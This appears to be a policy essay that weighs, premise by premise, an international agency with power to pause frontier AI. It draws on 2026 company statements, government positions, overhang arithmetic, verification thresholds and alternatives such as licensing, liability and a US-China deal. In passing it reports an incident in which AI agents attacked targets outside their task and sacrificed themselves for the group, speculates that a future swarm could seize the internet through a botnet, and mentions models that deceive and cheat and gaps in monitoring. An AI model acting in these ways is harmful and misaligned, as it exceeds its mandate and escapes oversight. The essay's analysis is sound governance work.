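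A fixed end date would avoid an endless pause, but developers might just wait for it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. Some people expect AI systems to do alignment research, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that people may be unable to trust systems that could. A pause that expired after a year unless members renewed it would require governments to review the evidence regularly, but a veto on renewal could end it too early.

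### Chips and ideas that pile up

Critics of a pause argue that factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so the first large training run afterward could produce a model far more capable than any that people have tested. Alaga and Schuett warn that such a leap could catch regulators off guard, and could even start a period in which AI advances extremely fast.

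A simple model gives a sense of the size of the jump. If the available chips multiply by c each year and training methods become a times as efficient, the effective computing power for one model grows over t years by

jump = (c × a)ᵗ

Suppose the number of chips doubles each year and methods improve threefold, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose also that restricting research would cut the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold.

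| What the pause covers | Jump after one year | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| Training runs and most research on methods | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Training runs, most research and new chips | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

The first row probably overstates the problem. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea works at scale. The same growth would have happened without a pause, but developers would have used it as they went along, and people would have seen the models in between and learned from their failures.

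Alaga and Schuett propose a pause that slows research on capabilities as well as release. Scher and colleagues go further and would ban much of that research. Restricting research makes the jump in capabilities smaller when the pause ends, but it adds the difficulties of policing ideas. It also hinders safety work, because some techniques for making a model behave better also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power for such work and capping how much more capable it may make a model.

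The agency could also lift the pause in steps. It might allow training runs three times larger than before, test the resulting models for three months, and then allow another threefold increase. A 36-fold jump would take four steps, or about a year. Developers would then build the intermediate models that a sudden restart would skip. The limit at each step has to account for better methods as well as more chips, or developers could make the whole jump in the first step.

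A pause can be lifted in steps only while the agreement lasts. If it collapsed, the stored chips and ideas would become available all at once to governments that no longer trusted each other. Scher and colleagues considered having states decommission existing chips, so that a state that broke the agreement could need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Under their draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision, but a government that had decided to race would have strong reason to refuse.

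## The argument for an agency with pause powers, premise by premise

An agency that could halt AI development would be costly, intrusive and hard to wind up, so its supporters need a strong argument. The argument has six premises:

1. The risk from frontier AI crosses borders and is grave enough to justify holding back a useful technology.
2. Developers' own assurances are not enough.
3. No company or state will hold back for long alone.
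4. Inspectors can check compliance well enough.
5. The agency would not abuse its power or let others abuse it.
6. An international agency would do the job better than the alternatives.

Anyone who firmly rejects one premise has a reason to oppose the agency, even if they accept the other five. Several people who sound like supporters of the agency have endorsed only the first three.

### What the companies asked for

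In 2026 the leading AI companies mostly supported being able to pause, but that didn't mean they supported a pause. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, but the systems needed to verify this don't exist yet. They also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they didn't propose an agency to do this.

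Four days later, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Such an organisation would be weaker than one that could order its members to slow down. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said in May that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, Altman described a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).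 In that version, the main penalty for breaking the rules would be losing access to American AI.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause".

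The signatories also disagree with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. By the evening of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many of the signatories were senior, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The number of signatories had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's press release, cited the letter in support of mandatory rules, although the signatories had not requested them.

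By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted progress itself to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, and said it does not mean halting training. Huamani and Chan summarised the four levels of international agreement he described, from most to least feasible. The table's last column adds what inspectors would need to check.

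| Level | What governments would agree | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Safeguards, and signs of secret use |
| 2 | Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | That each released model is the one that passed |
| 3 | A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | Research inside the developers |
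| 4 | "Full pacing", or even a pause, with a substantial limit on the overall rate of development | All large groups of chips, including undeclared ones |

Amodei mentioned an international body only at the second level, where it would set standards. He compared the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

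Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option to pause, although its chief executive would currently advise against using it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, came closest to the full proposal. He called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026). He left open which of the three should enforce the thresholds.

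### What governments said

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, describes how governments set out their positions at the UN in the third week of September. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. This may be the same text as the call for mandatory testing by 21 countries and the European Commission, because the dates and numbers are so close. On 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which amounts to a power to pause.

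A week later, on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed their own voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) pointed out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

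The American position leaves some room for dealing with China directly. Trump said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during his visit to Beijing in May, according to The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But on 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

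Bessent's prediction is untested. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, so it does not oppose all international bodies. But that plan focused on cooperation and access to technology and did not include a power to halt training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Their conclusion makes an agreement more plausible, but a government that declines to race could still refuse foreign inspectors.

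The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify. He argued that states may keep their most advanced work secret, and that the technology has many users, serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and fits into many other systems. He was commenting as an expert, so his view doesn't commit the Russian government.

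### A grave risk that crosses borders

Amodei bases his warning on the Hugging Face incident. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. They did little damage, which he attributes to their limited abilities. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would harm even a country with strict rules if the swarm came from a country without them.

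Rendall and his co-authors describe two more dangers, which come from racing itself. The country that starts the race may lose it, and fear of being overtaken may lead to war. AI makes that fear worse because governments can't count it as they count planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. Regular inspections might reduce this danger even if the agency never ordered a pause.

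The main doubt about the first premise is that it rests on forecasts. The incident injured nobody, and a swarm that can seize the internet does not yet exist. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about Anthropic's warning on self-improvement. Favaro and Clark themselves describe a future in which progress stalls, though they think it unlikely.

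Estimates of the danger vary enormously. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. The comparison supports caution, but a city can close a bridge on its own, and drivers can take another road. Halting frontier AI would require rival countries to agree, and people who need a new medicine may have no way to get it without AI.

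Even an unlikely attack can justify the agency's running costs. Suppose Amodei's botnet would do $300 billion in damage and the agency's budget is $1 billion a year. If the agency would prevent the attack, it pays for itself when the chance of one is above 1 in 300 each year.

Delay could cost far more than the budget. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that postponed this by a year would cost 6 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

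6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a year's pause would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.37 percentage points. Anyone who accepts even the low end of Soares's range could find such a pause worthwhile, provided it removed a reasonable share of the risk, but someone who puts the total risk at one in 10,000 could not. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

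The objection that a pause would delay AI's benefits probably overstates the loss, because a pause on training new models would leave existing ones in use. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can already do. That argument is more convincing for office software than for medical research, where a stronger model might find a drug that today's models can't.

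A pause is also only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now, since researchers can study models that deceive and cheat. But a pause could increase the danger if it let less careful developers take the lead.

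### Developers' assurances

Mitchell reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that alignment and monitoring at every laboratory, including OpenAI, are too weak for developers to keep scaling at full speed for long. This is unusually good evidence for the second premise because Pachocki knows the safeguards well and has no obvious commercial reason to disparage them. It also fits the gaps that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring.

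The best defence of self-regulation is Amodei's "race to the top", in which good practices spread through competition. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies take much more interest in those practices. Customers and the press can have the same effect.

The race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell whether a company monitors all of its training runs. Competition also discourages caution. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to sell shares to the public, according to Semafor, and shareholders may punish a company that holds back a profitable model. Amodei now wants legislation on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, so he evidently doesn't think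 the race to the top is enough by itself.

However, independence does not make weak tests stronger. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will go on behaving well when it matters. An agency's testers would face the same difficulty, but they could report a claim as unproven without losing revenue. The second premise also supports any outside checker, including a national one, so the case for an international agency needs further support.

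### Holding back alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model for the third premise. Two companies would both rather go slowly together than race each other. But each would most like to race while the other goes slowly, and would least like to be the only one to slow down. Each is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so they both race. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down unilaterally, according to Semafor.

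Their claim is too strong for short pauses, because OpenAI stopped some of its training for up to two weeks in 2026 while its rivals carried on. But two weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks researchers could use.

The gap between leaders and followers gives an idea of how much time one side can buy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If the leaders stopped and the followers kept their pace, then

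time until followers catch up = lag ÷ followers' speed

where a speed of 1 means that followers advance as fast as they do now. At that speed, a one-sided pause buys three months. If the pause lasted a year, the followers would be nine months ahead by the end of it.

The three months may be an underestimate. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers, so they might advance more slowly if the leaders paused. At half speed, they would need six months to catch up. The leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. And the gap varies by skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, which would take about a year to close at half speed. Even on these generous assumptions, a pause by American companies alone would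 barely reach the lower end of what Amodei wants.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a one-sided pause would end with the dangerous ability available to anyone, including criminals who would ignore an agency.

Favaro and Clark wrote that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. They may underrate the effect of a leader's example. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped for three months and published a clear explanation, governments would have better evidence of how seriously the company takes its concerns than a speech could give them. But the pause would be expensive, and the company couldn't be sure how governments would respond.

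Continuations argues that a negotiated slowdown would leave every company better off, because spending on data centres keeps growing while the returns to racing shrink. If that is true, companies would have little reason to cheat, and an agreement would need only light policing. But investors who expect the winner to take most of the market will not believe that every company would benefit.

### How much checking is enough

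The most serious objection to a pause is that a member could cheat and take the lead while honest members stopped. Favaro and Clark concede that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that the reward for secretly continuing is enormous.

"Well enough" can have a fairly exact meaning. Let G be what a state gains from a secret violation that succeeds, L what it loses if it is caught, and d the chance that inspectors catch it in time. Cheating does not pay when

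d × L > (1 − d) × G

which is the same as

d > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations. If the gain is four times the loss, they need to catch more than 80%, and at 19 times, more than 95%.

Improving the inspections is therefore only one way to satisfy the fourth premise. Members could also raise L by agreeing on penalties in advance, or by making clear that they would resume their own development as soon as they caught a violation. G depends on what governments believe about AI. If a government expects the first superintelligence to give it control of the world, it will see a gain so large that no realistic inspection could deter it, whereas a government that expects to lose control of the system it builds gains nothing by cheating. Convincing leaders of the first premise would do more for compliance than many technical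 improvements.

Kozyulin's objection is strong against the comprehensive ban he was discussing, because no inspectorate could watch everybody who uses AI or every product that contains it. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need sites that are hard to hide. His point about secrecy applies to both, since a military site could hide violations of either. The technical checks on declared data centres have so far had only small trials.

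Negotiators can also limit an agreement to what they can check. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, after five years of failed talks about a complete ban. They banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and left out underground explosions, because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside it. An AI treaty could similarly begin with training runs so large that only sites visible to satellites could complete them. The drawback is that developers would move to smaller runs and more efficient methods, just as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963 and continued for decades.

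### Concentrated power and capture

Aidan Gomez of Cohere criticized Amodei's plan for coordination among leading companies out of concern that it would concentrate power. He argued that the rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan reported. An agency with many member states would answer part of his complaint, because Canada, where Cohere is based, would have a say.

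But the agency would hold unusual power. Whoever controlled it could decide which countries get the most capable AI and when. Under Altman's proposal for a US-led forum, a country that fell out with the United States might lose access to technology that its hospitals and armed forces had come to need. Narrow powers would limit this kind of abuse without the drawbacks of a great-power veto. The agency could be allowed to halt only training above a published limit, for a fixed time and for reasons it must publish.

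Another abuse would be a pause that never ends. The signatory viemccoy warned of a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". An official who wrongly allows a disaster loses more than one who wrongly delays a cure, because the people the cure would have saved don't know who they are. Regulators therefore tend to say no. Deadlines and a duty to publish the estimated harm from each delay would counter that tendency.

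Critics of Anthropic also accuse the company of wanting regulation to hold back its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker's claim is hearsay. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion days before it raised the idea of a pause.

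The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but it fits other explanations too. A warning that regulators may need to stop a company's main product could just as easily frighten investors. The warning could also be right whatever the motives behind it.

Amodei replied in an August post, reproduced by the newsletter The Code, that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He added that Anthropic would want pacing to bind only the very best models and leave other companies free to catch up. Such a rule would hurt the leaders first, so it would be a poor way to build a monopoly.

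His reply holds only while the followers are behind. If they are three months behind and the leaders stand still, the rule binds them too after three months. From then on nobody can overtake, and the companies with the most customers, chips and money keep their advantage. An agency could limit this by charging the largest developers the most and giving smaller ones access to computing power for permitted research. It should also keep people with shares in AI companies out of its decisions.

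### The speed of diplomacy

The sixth premise faces a difficulty because states usually take years to create an agency, while AI changes within months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another of his kind.

Favaro and Clark make the same point about arms control, where governments took decades to build inspection systems and trust. If Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is right, even Guterres's proposed one-year timetable for a framework would be too slow.

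Supporters can answer that the first agreement need not include everyone. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Leaders can also act quickly when they are frightened, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in settling the Cuban missile crisis in 13 days. But a few leaders and their advisers make such fast agreements, and an agency with staff and laboratories would have to follow later. The speed objection is therefore a reason not to wait for an agency before acting, but a much weaker reason not to start building one.

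### Licensing, liability, a bilateral deal or an industry pact

**National licensing.** Aguirre wants every country to make companies guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, both before development and before release, and to shut out companies that can't comply. A government could do this without anyone else's consent. The United States already has parts of such a system. An executive order signed in June gives the government 30 days to do a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, according to The Journal. In the same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework built on state safety laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

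Licensing satisfies the second premise well, since a regulator can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. It satisfies the third less well. If only one country requires licences, its developers slow down and others catch up. A ban on sales also doesn't stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model for its own use.

**Liability.** Aguirre also wants companies to pay for the harm they cause and executives to face criminal charges if it is serious. Liability needs no inspectors, and it makes the people who know most about a model responsible for deciding whether it is safe. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion that risks causing $3 trillion in damage has a financial reason to take only a third of that risk into account. Courts also act after the harm, so liability doesn't help if a disaster leaves nobody alive to sue. It suits the many smaller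 harms that an international agency should leave alone.

The United States and China can negotiate a deal between themselves faster than 190 governments can, and most frontier developers work in one of the two countries. The Center for American Progress proposes five first steps, including an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a security threat grave enough to require slowing down, and a working group on testing. The incident hotline that the White House has begun to set up would cover much of the red phone proposal.

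A deal addresses the third premise, because each side would slow down only if the other did. It still depends on the fourth, and each government would have to rely on its own intelligence or admit the other's inspectors. Other countries would have to live with the result without a vote. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the coordination needed for any slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world. She wants governments to hold companies responsible for the risks and limit their access to electricity, water and other resources.

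**An industry pact.** Companies could in principle agree to a pact right away. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

American competition law is an obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow down, because it forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said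 that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are rarely enough. But a useful pact would need exactly the details such a plaintiff looks for, including common limits, dates and penalties. Even if the suit fails, it may therefore deter companies from writing a serious pact. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, though probably not for an agreement to hold back products. A pact among American companies would also leave out their Chinese rivals.

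| Option | Can it stop work before harm? | Who checks the developer? | Does it bind foreign rivals? | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Yes | A national regulator | Only those that sell in the country | Favouring national companies |
| Liability | Only by deterrence | Courts, after the harm | Only if victims can sue and collect | Rich companies outlasting victims in court |
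| US-China deal | Yes, while both keep it | Each government checks the other | Yes, in the two leading countries | Two powers dividing the technology between them |
| Industry pact | Yes, while members keep it | Auditors, if the members agree | Only those that join | A cartel |
| International agency | Yes, if members enforce its orders | International inspectors | Yes, in all member states | Powerful members using it against rivals |

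The most serious alternative to the agency is for the United States and China to each license their own developers and promise each other to apply the same limits. Their own regulators would then order any pause and could enforce it through police and courts, which an international agency would lack.

The combination has no good way to settle an accusation. If the United States claimed that a Chinese laboratory had broken the limit and China denied it, neither would have reason to trust the other's evidence, and other countries could not judge between them. An international inspectorate could settle such disputes by counting chips, running tests and publishing its findings, while governments kept the power to halt work. The sixth premise is therefore much easier to defend for an agency that only verifies than for one that also orders pauses. The power to order pauses would be worth adding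 if governments refused to act on findings they accepted as true, but those governments could probably ignore the agency's orders too.
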